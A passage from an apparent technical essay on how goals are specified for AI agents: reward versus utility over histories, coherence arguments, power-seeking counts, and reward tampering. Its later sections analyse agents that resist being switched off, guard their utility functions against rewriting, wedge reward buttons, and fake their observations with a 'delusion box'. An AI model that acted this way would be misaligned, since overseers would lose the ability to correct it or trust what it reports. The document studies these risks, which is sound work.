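In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) prove that learning which deterministic policy is best gives an observer exactly n log₂ m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions. The result assumes that the reward depends only on the state and varies between states, and that the observer starts out treating every set of transition probabilities as equally likely.

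If one policy is best in an environment, we can make any other policy best by swapping the effects of the two policies' chosen actions in every state where those actions differ. By symmetry, with n states and m actions, each of the mⁿ policies is best in an equal share of environments, so learning which one is best shrinks the set of possible environments by a factor of mⁿ. With 100 states and four actions, that is 200 bits of information, exactly the size of the policy written out as a table. Once the owner has fixed a reward, the rest of the information in the policy comes from the environment.

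A reward for copying π is the opposite extreme, because it makes π best in every environment. Knowing the best policy then reveals nothing about which environment the agent is in. The theorem does not cover this reward because the reward depends on actions. Most real tasks presumably fall between the two extremes, and real environments are far from a uniform draw. The same motor command usually has similar effects in neighbouring places, so a good policy for a real robot contains far fewer than n log₂ m bits of information.

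### Dividing a policy into a planner and a reward

Behaviour alone does not determine how many of the bits that describe it belong to the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation and tries to infer what the person wants. They represent the person as a reward R and a planner p, which turns any reward into a policy. A pair (p, R) fits the behaviour if p(R) = π, where π is the person's policy. Three peculiar pairs always fit. The last column applies them to someone who waters a plant once a day.

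| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Follows π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Wants nothing, and waters from habit |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for π's action, 0 for others | Wants to do exactly what they do |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for π's action, 0 for others | Wants to do anything else, and always fails |

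Each planner-reward pair needs only the program for π and a constant amount of extra code. No pair that fits π can be much shorter than the program for π, because running its planner on its reward yields π. So all three pairs are close to the shortest possible, and a preference for short explanations gives no reason to reject them.

Sensible explanations have a similar problem. If a planner p and a reward R fit a person's behaviour, so does −R with a planner that reverses the sign of its input before running p. The two pairs are almost equally long and predict the same behaviour in every situation, but giving a competent planner the reward from the wrong pair would produce the opposite of what the person wanted.

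Counting running time as well as length does not remove these pairs. The planner that ignores its reward runs about as fast as π, and the other two planners can be nearly as fast if they are allowed to read the reward's source code. Limiting only the reward's length favours the zero reward, while limiting only the planner's length favours the planners that look one step ahead. Requiring the two lengths to be similar excludes all three pairs, but it allows mixtures that use one pair's method in some states and another's elsewhere.

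Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any explanation most people would accept is longer than these. It would have to include, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number sways the price a person will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. People's judgements of what is rational also differ between cultures, and their judgements about their own values can change with the order of the questions. The conjecture is plausible but unproven, and could hardly be proved without a formal definition of an acceptable explanation. An owner who writes the utility and installs the planner avoids this problem, but anyone who wants to learn a goal from behaviour needs assumptions about people beyond a preference for simple explanations.

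### Small goals with enormous policies

The planning bound doesn't limit how long the policy's program can run. If the policy has to act in reasonable time, it may need far more space than the goal and the environment together. Researchers usually study this with circuits, which are fixed networks of logic gates. A circuit's size limits both the number of bits in its description and the time it takes to run.

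Liberatore (2004), in *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies*, describes states with yes-or-no variables, and transitions and rewards with circuits. A problem with ten coins and one action to toss each coin takes a few lines to describe this way. A state-by-state description requires 2¹⁰ states and 10 × 2²⁰ (about ten million) transition probabilities.

He then constructs a task with a small description whose best policy is very large. In outline, it goes as follows:

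1. Chance draws a logical formula about n yes-or-no variables. The formula is a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z", all of which must hold.
2. The agent declares the formula satisfiable, meaning that some setting of the variables makes it true, or unsatisfiable.
3. Chance picks a setting of the variables at random.
4. A declaration of "unsatisfiable" earns 2 in any case. A declaration of "satisfiable" earns 2ⁿ⁺¹ if the random setting makes the formula true, and 1 if it does not.

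With three variables there are eight settings. If just one of them makes the formula true, declaring "satisfiable" earns (16 + 7 × 1)/8 = 2.875 on average, which is more than 2. If none does, it earns 1. The best policy therefore declares "satisfiable" exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

The reward is easy to compute, since it only has to check one setting. The best policy has to solve satisfiability, the standard example of a hard problem, for every formula. Liberatore proves that if circuits of polynomial size could always represent best policies, then the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of increasingly hard classes of problems, would collapse to its second level. Computer scientists consider that unlikely. If the hierarchy does not collapse, the theorem implies that the space a policy may need grows faster than any polynomial, which is a weaker result than the exponential growth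 described in his introduction. The state in his construction records everything that has happened, so the reward is in effect a utility over histories.

None of this contradicts the planning bound, because a short program can decide satisfiability by trying all 2ⁿ settings of the n variables. With 100 variables, there are about 10³⁰ settings.

Even a policy that is only reasonably good may have to be just as large. *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics*, by Allender, Arora and colleagues, describes a task whose goal is simple to state, because the reward depends on a single bit of the state. The agent exchanges messages with a simple randomized checker and gets the reward if the checker accepts at the end. If small circuits cannot solve every problem that a computer can solve with limited memory and unlimited time, then for infinitely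 many sizes of this task, no policy computed by a polynomial-size circuit earns an expected reward within a polynomial factor of the best possible.

Similar gaps appear in work on neural networks. *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an environment whose transition rule has a constant number of pieces but whose best policy has exponentially many linear pieces. *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that, in a broad class of environments, constant-depth circuits of polynomial size can compute the reward and the transitions, but constant-depth circuits need exponential size to compute the optimal Q-function, which gives the best return achievable after each action in each state. Deeper circuits for the Q-function might be much smaller.

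A policy can also be far shorter than a model of the environment. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example in which the transitions are complicated but the reward is zero everywhere, so "always wait" is an optimal policy. A thermostat is a more useful example. Its policy, "heat when the room is below 20 degrees", fits in one line, whereas a model of how air moves through the house could fill a book.

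### When learning the goal is easier

People who train agents face a practical version of this comparison when they decide whether to train an agent to produce good actions directly or have it learn a goal and then plan how to achieve it. Christiano discusses this choice in *Learn policies or goals?* because he had proposed an agent that takes whatever action its human overseer would most approve of. One objection to his proposal was that the simplest description of a policy often consists of a goal and a model of the world, so learning the goal should take less data and computation.

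Christiano accepts the observation but denies that it counts against his proposal. He asks the reader to imagine having to earn the approval of an alien overseer. One workable strategy is to watch the aliens, infer what they value, and help them get it. An agent trained for approval can use this strategy too, and needs only enough feedback to confirm a few general hypotheses, such as that the overseer approves of actions with desirable results. It can learn the rest by observing how the aliens behave. The description of the approval-seeking policy may then consist of a goal, a world model and a planner, plus a short instruction.

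He does not state conditions under which the goal is the shorter description, but the two bounds suggest some. The goal can be much shorter than the policy if most of the policy's content comes from the environment and the planner. The advantage is greatest when the agent needs the world model anyway, or when one goal must work in many environments. For a thermostat in a single house, it is better to learn the policy.

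A stronger claim is that short goals generalise better than short policies. Armstrong and Mindermann report the usual view that a reward function is a much more succinct and robust description of a task than a policy, especially when the task requires planning. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) offers a related hypothesis for why training a language model against a learned reward model often works better than training it directly on the same data. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, so the reward model may be a simpler function than the policy and may need fewer examples to learn.

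A standard calculation shows why simplicity would help. Suppose a learner chooses among 2ᵏ candidate rules, one of which is correct, and picks any rule that agrees with all the examples. To have an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to see

(k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

independent examples. For 5% error with 95% confidence, a 100-bit rule needs about 1,450 examples and a 1,000-bit rule about 13,900.

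The formula applies equally to goals and policies, so a goal has an advantage over a policy only if it is shorter. A utility function that copies π is slightly longer than π, and an agent that maximises it behaves exactly as π does in every new situation.

The formula also applies only to cases like the examples. A policy that errs in 5% of typical situations will err about that often in use, provided its mistakes don't lead to unfamiliar situations. A utility function that scores 5% of typical histories wrongly may do much worse, because a planner searches for high-scoring histories and can find ones that are scored wrongly. Suppose a robot learns the goal "press the tap button once a day" in a house where pressing the button always waters the plant. The intended goal, "get the soil wet once a day", is about as short and fits the same examples. In a house where the button is disconnected,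 a robot with the wrong goal will find an efficient way to press it and let the plant die.

The claim is strongest when the goal is correct and only the environment changes, as when the robot moves to the house with the dry tap. But the robot still needs data about the new house and time to plan.

### Bits, data and time

An owner comparing formats has to consider at least four quantities: the bits needed to state the objective, the data needed to learn it, the time needed to evaluate it, and the time needed to optimise it. An objective can need little of one and a lot of another. The rule "score 1 if the first move wins chess against perfect play" is short, but scoring a single history by it could take longer than anyone can wait. Looking up a score in a random table of a million histories is almost instant, even though the table takes many more bits to state.

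The random table is also hard to learn, because seeing the scores of some histories gives no information about the others. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) states more generally that a process is not PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if its rewards and transitions can depend on the history in any way. PAC is the same kind of guarantee as in the calculation above. Learning is feasible only under some restriction, such as the finite memory of a reward machine.

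Time to evaluate can mean the time to score one history or the time to score a policy. In another of Liberatore's constructions, chance sets n variables one at a time, and the reward is 1 if the result makes a given formula true. Scoring one history is quick. The policy's expected reward is the fraction of all 2ⁿ settings that make the formula true, and deciding whether that fraction exceeds a given threshold is as hard as deciding whether at least half of the settings make the formula true. Sampling helps if an estimate is good enough, since 10,000 runs give the fraction with a standard error of at most 0.005. But that many runs will almost certainly not distinguish a probability of one in a billion from zero, which matters if the event is a disaster.

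Finding a good policy is usually harder still. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) shows that when circuits describe an environment's transitions and rewards, getting within a fixed margin of the best stationary policy is EXP-hard. This means it provably takes exponential time in the worst case.

A utility function over histories can be short to state but hard to optimize. Suppose a robot goes through a list of forty whole numbers, taking or skipping each one. The utility is 1 if the numbers it took add up to a given target, and 0 otherwise. Stating this utility takes little more space than the list, and scoring a history takes one addition per number. But finding the best policy requires solving the subset-sum problem, for which no known method is fast in all cases, and forty numbers have about a trillion subsets. Adding a running total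 to the state helps if the target is 1,000, because few totals matter, but helps much less if the numbers have twelve digits.

Santos and colleagues use the same problem to prove a hardness result for objectives judged on a single run, such as exploring evenly or matching a demonstrator. It is NP-hard to decide whether some deterministic policy with access to the whole history keeps the objective below a given threshold, even if the objective is smooth and convex. Convexity usually makes optimisation easy, but it doesn't here because the agent gets only one run and its choices are discrete. Their planning algorithms may therefore need more than polynomial time in the worst case.

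An agent can avoid the worst-case size if it is trained to find a good policy rather than the best one. In *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026) let rewards and observations depend on the entire history, but give the agent a small internal state that it updates at each step. They train the update rule and the policy together to increase expected reward. In five test environments, this method compared well with two others that train the internal state to predict future observations instead.

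Their guarantee bounds the slope of expected reward with respect to the agent's parameters. After K episodes of H steps, the average squared slope is at most proportional to H³·⁵/√K, ignoring logarithmic factors. Doubling the length of an episode therefore requires about 2⁷ = 128 times as many episodes to keep the same bound. Even when the slope reaches zero, the agent may only have found a policy that no small adjustment improves, and a much better one may exist.

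## Why every behaviour maximises some utility over histories

Any deterministic policy, however foolish, maximises the utility function that assigns 1 to histories consistent with that policy and 0 to all others. We therefore can't predict anything about an agent's behaviour from the fact that it maximises some utility over histories. Critics have used this fact against an influential argument that advanced AI systems will pursue goals in dangerous ways. It also affects whether an agent's owner gains anything from a more expressive format for specifying goals.

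### From coherence to goals

A traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco ends up back at the start and $150 poorer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued that strong optimisation removes waste this obvious, so a sufficiently optimised agent will look coherent to us. A coherent agent satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, or similar ones, and so maximises some expected utility.

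A powerful maximiser sounds dangerous because some means, which researchers call convergent instrumental goals, are useful for almost any end. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists resources, information and cognitive enhancement as examples, since each increases an agent's power to achieve its goals. Staying switched on is another example.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that coherence does not imply goals in the first place. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs his objection, and AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* gives a similar version. Applied to histories, it goes as follows:

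1. Every behaviour maximises some utility over histories.
2. Some behaviours are not directed at any goal.
3. So an agent can maximise a utility over histories without being directed at any goal.
4. The reasons for expecting an agent to gather resources or resist being switched off apply only if it has goals that those things would serve.
5. So the fact that an agent maximises some utility over histories gives no reason to expect such behaviour.

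Premise 1 needs a small qualification for policies that randomise. Such a policy can't be the only best policy under a utility over histories, but it is one of the best under a utility that gives every history the same score. If the observer has seen only one history, the premise is even easier to satisfy, because a utility can give 1 to that history and 0 to the rest.

Premise 2 depends on what "goal-directed" means. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, applies the term to an agent that consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Shah relies on the intuitive meaning. His hard case is a robot that only twitches, though it might contain an excellent model of the world that has no influence on its motors. If we say the robot's goal is to twitch exactly as it does, then a falling rock also has a goal, and knowing that something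 has a goal no longer helps us predict what it will do.

We have good reason not to expect a superintelligent twitching robot, because nobody would want to build one. But this reason relies on a fact about the builders, and the coherence argument was supposed to work without such facts.

### Two utilities for the twitching robot

The robot looks harmless, but a robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible might not be. Suppose the battery lasts for ten steps, and plugging into a charger takes one step and provides power for a hundred more. Here are two utilities that might describe the robot:

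| Course of events | 1 if every action is a twitch, otherwise 0 | Number of twitches |
|---|---|---|
| Twitch ten times, then run out of power | 1 | 10 |
| Twitch nine times, plug in, twitch a hundred times | 0 | 109 |

A robot that maximises the number of twitches will use the charger, and has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. A robot with the all-or-nothing utility runs down its battery and stops. The two robots behave identically in a room without a charger, so watching one there cannot reveal which utility it has. The construction that works for every policy guarantees only the all-or-nothing utility, and that utility gives no reason for alarm.

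Converting a utility into rewards can easily erase this difference. If each twitch gets a reward of 1, the total is the number of twitches, so the robot does best by going to the charger. The original policy stays best only if the rewards stop for good after the first action that isn't a twitch. Twitching nine times and then going to the charger then gives a total of 9, while twitching until the power runs out gives 10.

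Similarly, a slightly wrong utility need not lead to disaster. If someone mistakenly gives the top score to one extra history, in which the robot twitches and a bystander stubs a toe, the worst result is the stubbed toe. Disaster is a much more serious worry when a utility gets a broad concept wrong, for example by counting people as happy whenever they smile.

### Snapshots of the world

Richard Ngo examined this dispute in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). He points out that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern preferences at a single moment, including preferences between lotteries the agent never faces. Yudkowsky's argument concerns what an agent visibly does over time. To connect the axioms to his argument, one has to decide what counts as an outcome.

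The circular trip is coherent if an outcome is the entire course of the world, because the traveller may like courses of events that contain circular trips. But if an outcome is a snapshot of the world at one moment, the trip is a mistake. Suppose each city has a fixed value per day and the traveller may stay in any of them. One city must be worth at least as much per day as each of the others, so a traveller already there cannot gain by paying to leave.

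Ngo concludes that Yudkowsky must have snapshots in mind, but finds no theorem that requires an agent to value snapshots. He also gives examples of reasonable preferences that this reading excludes. An author might want at least one person to read a book in every year of the next thousand. There might be no single moment that contains evidence of success, because the records of earlier readers may be lost or forged. Shah suggested a musician who wants to play a whole song, and would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had already played the rest. People who think it matters how they act, as well as what results, also care about more than snapshots.

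Even with snapshots, the traveller never returns to quite the same state. On the second arrival in San Francisco the traveller is older, perhaps sunburnt, and remembers the trip. If those differences may matter to the traveller, the trip is coherent again. An observer can call it a mistake only after deciding which differences to ignore, and no coherence theorem makes that decision. Ngo therefore prefers to drop formal coherence as a predictor of real behaviour and speak of goal-directedness, which is openly subjective. (He later added that he was no longer confident his two definitions were useful, though he stood by the general point.)

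His two objections are in tension. Adding memory to the state lets us express the author's wish, just as the "watered today" flag lets a Markov reward express the watering chore. But each addition makes more states count as different, and with a complete memory no behaviour is incoherent. Calling an agent coherent is therefore informative only relative to a limited list of things the state records.

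### Drawing a utility at random

The triviality argument shows that harmless utilities exist, but not how common they are. Alexander Turner's work addresses this by counting. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves that in Markov decision processes, where the agent sees the full state and gets Markov rewards, the best policies tend to keep power over the environment if it has certain symmetries. Turner then applied the same kind of counting to utilities over histories, and the results differed greatly depending on whether the utility could depend on the agent's actions.

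In his example, an agent watches a black-and-white picture through a webcam and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips pixel 1 on its first move, it "dies", and its later actions no longer affect the picture. After any other first move, it can still change the picture.

If the picture has four pixels and an episode lasts three steps, the agent has 4 × 4 = 16 ways to continue after its first flip. If it first flips pixel 2, 3 or 4, the webcam shows a different sequence of pictures for each continuation, which makes 48 sequences across the three pixels. But if it flips pixel 1 first, the webcam shows the same sequence for all 16 continuations.

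If each possible outcome gets a score drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, every outcome is equally likely to have the highest score. We can therefore find how often death is best by counting outcomes.

| What the utility depends on | Outcomes if the agent survives | Outcomes if it dies | Chance that dying is best | The same for 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and pictures | 48 | 16 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
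| Pictures only | 48 | 1 | 1/49 | about 1 in 10³⁰ |
| Last picture only | 8 | 1 | 1/9 | 1/9 |

If the utility depends on actions and pictures, all 64 courses of action are equally likely to be best. Each of the four possible first moves, including pixel 1, is therefore best a quarter of the time. Nothing favours survival, and the best behaviour typically looks like random twitching.

If the utility depends on pictures alone, survival is almost always better, because a surviving agent has many more chances to reach a high score. If only the last picture matters, the advantage is smaller and does not grow with the length of the episode. Each step flips exactly one pixel, so only half of the sixteen possible pictures can appear at the end, however long the agent plays. (This row assumes that the last picture includes a mark showing whether the agent survived.)

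Turner's result for utilities over observations doesn't require a uniform distribution. It holds if we start with any utility and shuffle its scores among the sequences of pictures in every possible way. If we compare only pixel 1, which leads to death, with pixel 2, at least 16/17 of the shuffled utilities score some sequence after pixel 2 at least as high as the one after pixel 1. With a picture of 10,000 pixels and an episode of 50 steps, 10,000⁴⁹ = 10¹⁹⁶ sequences can follow pixel 2, so at most about one in 10¹⁹⁶ shuffled utilities scores death strictly higher than all of them.

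### What the counting assumes

The theorem assumes finitely many actions, observations and steps, and an agent that picks a best policy. It also requires that relabelling the histories can turn the set of outcomes available after one action into part of the set available after the other. In a deterministic environment, this condition always holds when one action leaves more sequences of observations open than the other. In a stochastic environment, it can fail. For example, if every option after pixel 1 is an even lottery between two histories, and every option after pixel 2 is an even lottery among three, no relabelling can turn a two-history lottery into a three-history one.

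Chance also makes the balance between actions inexact when the utility depends on both actions and observations. Suppose an agent has one choice left between two options. In a quiet room, each option leads to one certain history, and the better of two random scores averages 0.67. In a noisy room, each option leads to one of two equally likely histories, so its expected utility is the average of two scores. The better of two such averages has a mean of only 0.62. So the quiet room is slightly better on average under a random utility, even though the noisy room has twice as many possible histories.

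In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption that the agent follows a best policy, because trained agents need not be even approximately optimal. They require only that the agent's way of deciding be retargetable, meaning roughly that changing its objective redirects its choices. They found that this is enough to produce a tendency to seek power, and that many ways of deciding are retargetable, from optimal choice to choices based on learning.

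A weakness of both counts is that no owner picks a utility at random. Almost all utilities over long histories are far too long to write down, so what holds for nearly all of them may not hold for the ones someone would write. Shuffling usually turns a short utility into a very long one. If the picture freezes when the agent dies, "1 if the picture never changes after the first step" is a very short utility that makes dying best. Turner's theorem does not establish how often short utilities favour survival.

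Observations can also include the agent's actions. Suppose the webcam shows a row of lights that report the agent's latest action, even after the agent has lost control of the picture. Death then leads to sixteen different sequences of observations instead of one, and the chance that dying is best rises from 1/49 back to 1/4. Ngo makes the same point with the traveller's memory. Once the world contains a full record of what the agent did, no two courses of action lead to the same outcome.

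### Pressure towards coherence

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but maintains that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace suggests that even if coherence is compatible with any behaviour, there may be a force that pushes agents towards goal-directed behaviour as they change. On this view, coherence restricts which behaviour can go with which internal features, but not behaviour alone.

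A robot with mixed motives shows how such a force could work. Suppose it keeps a plant alive and bases some of its decisions on an internal estimate of the plant's health, but it also twitches and sometimes knocks over the pot. The twitching is a mistake by the standard that already guides some of its decisions. If the robot can modify itself, it has a reason to remove the twitch, and a designer who wants healthy plants would remove it too. The robot that only twitches has no such reason, because the twitching doesn't interfere with any other aim it has.

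Training can put outside pressure on an agent's behaviour. If a courier robot's trainers reward it for parcels delivered, a robot that drives in circles gets little reward, and training will tend to remove the circling. A utility function that scores circular trips highest still exists, but it doesn't describe what this training tends to produce. This is a good answer to anyone who expects real systems to have arbitrary utilities, though it depends on the trainers having rewarded deliveries. The argument for danger then rests on two claims. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, and the second, which is the most that coherence supports, is that caring about outcomes leads it to gather resources and avoid being switched off.

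In the comments on Grace's post, Ngo replied that the missing piece is a better account of what goals are. He compared utilities to health points in a video game. Such points might help a doctor decide whom to treat first, but they would badly mislead a designer trying to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an argument showing that doctors should use such points would still be a great advance. Both can be right, because a number can help rank options without describing the mechanism that produces them.

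### Does a limit on size help?

Requiring the utility to be short is one way to give some content to the claim that an agent maximises a utility. Real agents have limited memory, so this requirement doesn't assume that they have goals. It excludes behaviour without any pattern, because an agent would need an impossibly large table to produce it.

A limit on the length of utilities does not exclude the twitching robot, because "twitch at every step" is a very short policy and the utility that copies it is short too. Such a limit therefore cannot separate agents with goals from simple devices.

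Comparing description lengths works better. Suppose a robot waters plants well in a hundred differently plumbed houses, and its policy for each house takes 200 bits, so listing them all takes 20,000. If a 500-bit utility and a 500-bit planner, applied to the floor plans, reproduce all hundred policies, an observer who already has the plans can describe the behaviour in 1,000 bits. Unlike the list, the utility and planner also predict what the robot will do in the next house. For the twitching robot, a utility and a planner save nothing, because the policy was already shorter than the two together.

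This makes "the robot pursues a goal" a claim that evidence could refute, unlike "the robot maximises some utility over histories". It doesn't fully identify the goal, because, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, the opposite goal combined with a planner that reverses its input gives the same predictions and is almost as short to describe.

### Does a limit to outcomes help?

The other proposal is to let utilities depend only on outcomes, such as the final picture, the number of parcels delivered or the wetness of the soil. This excludes the utility that rewards following a given policy, unless the outcomes reveal every action. It also brings back the tendency to stay in control, since a robot whose utility depends on how many parcels arrive has a use for a charged battery.

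As a reply to Shah, though, the proposal is circular. The dispute is over whether a capable agent must care about outcomes, and the proposed definition admits only preferences about outcomes. The restriction needs independent support, most plausibly from what people want from machines. Customers pay for delivered parcels, not for particular movements of a robot's arm. Shah himself thinks people are likely to build goal-directed systems for such reasons. The strength of this support depends on how people train a given system. Christiano's agent, for example, takes whatever action its overseer would most approve of. It learns from judgements of actions, though the overseer may approve of an action because of its results.

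The restriction also has a cost for the owner. Someone who forbids a robot to lie usually means to forbid the lie even where it would lead to a better result. Such a rule needs a utility that can see actions. A single rule like this doesn't bring back the whole problem, because it leaves the agent's other choices to depend on outcomes, but a long enough list of rules would amount to writing the policy by hand. (Whether the outcome is something in the agent's history or a fact about the world outside it is a further question.)

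### What an owner should compare

Saying that a robot maximises some utility over histories is empty, because every behaviour does. Specifying a particular utility is informative. From "water exactly once a day", we can predict a great deal about what a competent robot will do, including in houses it has never seen. The emptiness is therefore a concern for an observer who infers a utility from behaviour, but not for an owner who writes one down, since the owner has already chosen which utility the robot should maximise.

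If every deterministic policy is best under some function in a format, choosing that format rules out none of them, and the owner still has to do all the work of choosing the function. A utility over policies is more expressive and helps even less, since it can give 1 to any policy by name. Greater expressive power helps only if the owner has a task that it makes possible to state, or lets them state more briefly.

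The same objection applies to history-based rewards. For any deterministic policy π, a reward of 1 at each step while every action so far has matched π, and 0 for ever after the first departure, makes π best. The objection also applies to Markov rewards that depend on the action, because they can penalise every departure from a policy that depends only on the current state. These rewards still rule out many sets and rankings of policies, so the objection applies most directly to the weakest sense of "express", in which a function need only make one policy best. Markov rewards that depend only on the state rule out more, including the circular trip between three cities where the traveller could have stayed put.

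In interactions with a last step, a few extra lines of code can convert history-based rewards into a utility over histories by adding them up, or convert the utility into rewards by giving all of it at the last step. A limit on description length alone therefore hardly separates what the two formats can express. They differ much more under limits on structure, such as a fixed amount of memory or a reward that depends only on the latest step.

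## Received reward, computed utility and the state of the world

An agent can receive its scores from outside as part of what it observes, or it can compute them by running a scoring program on the histories it predicts. Both arrangements can be described as a utility function over histories, since summing the rewards in a history gives a utility for that history. They differ in what the agent can gain by interfering with the source of its scores. Neither guarantees that the agent cares about anything outside its history, such as whether a diamond is still in a room.

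### A number that arrives and a number the agent computes

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an extreme case of the first arrangement. It considers every program that could be producing its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and drops those that conflict with what it has seen. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run it, but it is a convenient model of a very capable agent.

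AIXI's reward is part of its observation. Suppose the owner of the watering robot presses a button every evening if the plant got its water, which sends a reward of 1. AIXI in the robot's place would try to predict when the 1s arrive. If it could wedge the button down, the 1s would come every evening without any watering. It might fully understand that the owner wants a healthy plant and use that knowledge only to predict when the owner will press the button.

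In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) reports Daniel Dewey's 2011 complaint that reinforcement learning agents will alter their environment to get rewards whether or not they achieve what their designers intended. Dewey's alternative, the observation-utility maximiser, computes a utility U(h) for each history it predicts and weights it by the history's probability. In AIXI's formula, this means replacing the sum of rewards r₁ + … + rₘ with U(h). The agent then gains nothing by wedging the reward button down, unless U counts button presses.

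The change also gives the agent a reason to protect its utility function. Suppose it will choose A or B twice, and someone will rewrite its utility function between the two choices.

| Choices | Present utility | Utility after the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 10 | −1 |
| A, then B | −1 | 10 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0 |
| B, then B | 1 | 1 |

An agent that judges the future by its present utility function and foresees the rewrite starts with B. If it started with A, its later self would choose B, and that outcome is worth −1 by its present utility function. Preventing the rewrite would allow "A, then A", so the agent would give up as much as 9 units of utility to prevent it. An agent that judges each future by whatever utility function it will have by then would not object to the rewrite, and would welcome one that gives every history the top score. Hibbard proves, under some standard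 assumptions, that agents that judge the future by their present utility functions will not choose to modify them.

Dewey's agent has this protection because it compares futures using the program it has now, and never tries to maximise the output of a future program. Having a program compute the score is not enough, since in most reinforcement learning a program already computes the reward and sends it to the agent. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats that program as an object in the world, whose source code or output the agent may have an incentive to alter. If the program learns from human feedback, the agent may also influence the feedback.

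Received rewards have one practical advantage. The owner can look at the plant each evening and decide whether to give a reward of 1 without ever writing down a criterion, whereas a computed utility needs a written criterion from the start.

### The delusion box

A computed utility stops an agent from gaining by wedging the button, but the agent may still be able to fake its observations. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau studied this possibility with a device they call a delusion box. The box sits between the world and the agent's senses and runs any program the agent gives it, so the agent can replace its real observations. They considered four agents, all modelled on AIXI.

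| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Rewards in its observations | Sets the reward to 1 and leaves the rest alone |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations show the goal, halved for each step of delay | Shows itself the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Number of observations it predicts correctly | Shows itself something predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | How improbable its history was beforehand | Does not keep using the box |

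The reinforcement-learning agent need not be certain that the box exists. Let P be its probability that it does, and r the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box yields at least P per step. Leaving it alone yields at most Pr + (1 − P), because rewards never exceed 1. The agent therefore uses the box once

P > 1/(2 − r).

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, a probability of 2/3 is enough. If it earns 0.9, the agent needs about 0.91.

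The goal-seeking agent matters most here, because it computes its own utility and receives no reward. Its utility depends only on observations, so a faked sight of the goal is worth as much as a real one. If it could reach the goal honestly in ten steps or fake the necessary observations in three, and utility halves with each step, the box is worth using whenever its chance of success is above 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1/128. Faking its observations also stops the agent from seeing the real world, a loss the reinforcement-learning agent avoids.

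The knowledge-seeking agent gains little from the box, because it already knows what a program it wrote itself will show it. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for general AI, but it seems poorly suited to an owner who wants a plant watered. Hibbard similarly objects that the agent depends on a very specialised utility.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a special case with only two possible agent programs, they argue that the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to preserve its code. The box already gives it perfect reward for as long as it survives, so it only has to survive. They present their results as arguments and prove only some of them.

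### The diamond and the camera

Suppose a robot looks after a diamond for one night. In the morning its camera shows either "diamond" or "empty". The robot has three options:

- Lock the door. The diamond stays with probability 0.9.
- Do nothing. The diamond stays with probability 0.5.
- Cover the camera with a photograph of the diamond. The diamond again stays with probability 0.5, but the camera is certain to show "diamond".

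The owner's utility is 1 if the diamond is there and 0 if it is not. Locking the door has an expected utility of 0.9, and each of the other two options has an expected utility of 0.5.

No utility that depends only on the picture can reproduce this ranking. Let x be the utility of seeing "diamond" and y the utility of seeing "empty". Locking then scores 0.9x + 0.1y, doing nothing scores 0.5x + 0.5y, and covering the camera scores x. Locking beats doing nothing only if x is greater than y, but it beats covering the camera only if y is greater than x.

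The solution is to make the utility function take the actions as input too, and to assign each history the expected utility of the world given everything in that history.

| History | Probability that the diamond is there | Utility of the history |
|---|---|---|
| Lock, "diamond" | 1 | 1 |
| Lock, "empty" | 0 | 0 |
| Do nothing, "diamond" | 1 | 1 |
| Do nothing, "empty" | 0 | 0 |
| Cover, "diamond" | 0.5 | 0.5 |

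Covering the camera now scores 0.5, exactly what it is worth to the owner. The history records the action "cover", so the picture that follows is not evidence about the diamond and doesn't raise the utility, even without an added penalty for cheating. If the robot locked the door and then covered the camera, it would still score 0.9, correctly, because the diamond would be just as safe.

The same method works for any finite interaction. Let w be a possible world, described fully enough to settle how every chance event in it would turn out, and let P(w) be its prior probability. Write w(h) for the probability that w produces the observations in h if the agent takes the actions in h, and π(h) for the probability that policy π takes those actions if it gets those observations. The expected utility of π is

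J(π) = Σ P(w) · w(h) · π(h) · U(w, h), summed over all worlds w and histories h.

Now define the utility of a history as

Û(h) = Σ P(w) w(h) U(w, h) / Σ P(w) w(h), with both sums over worlds.

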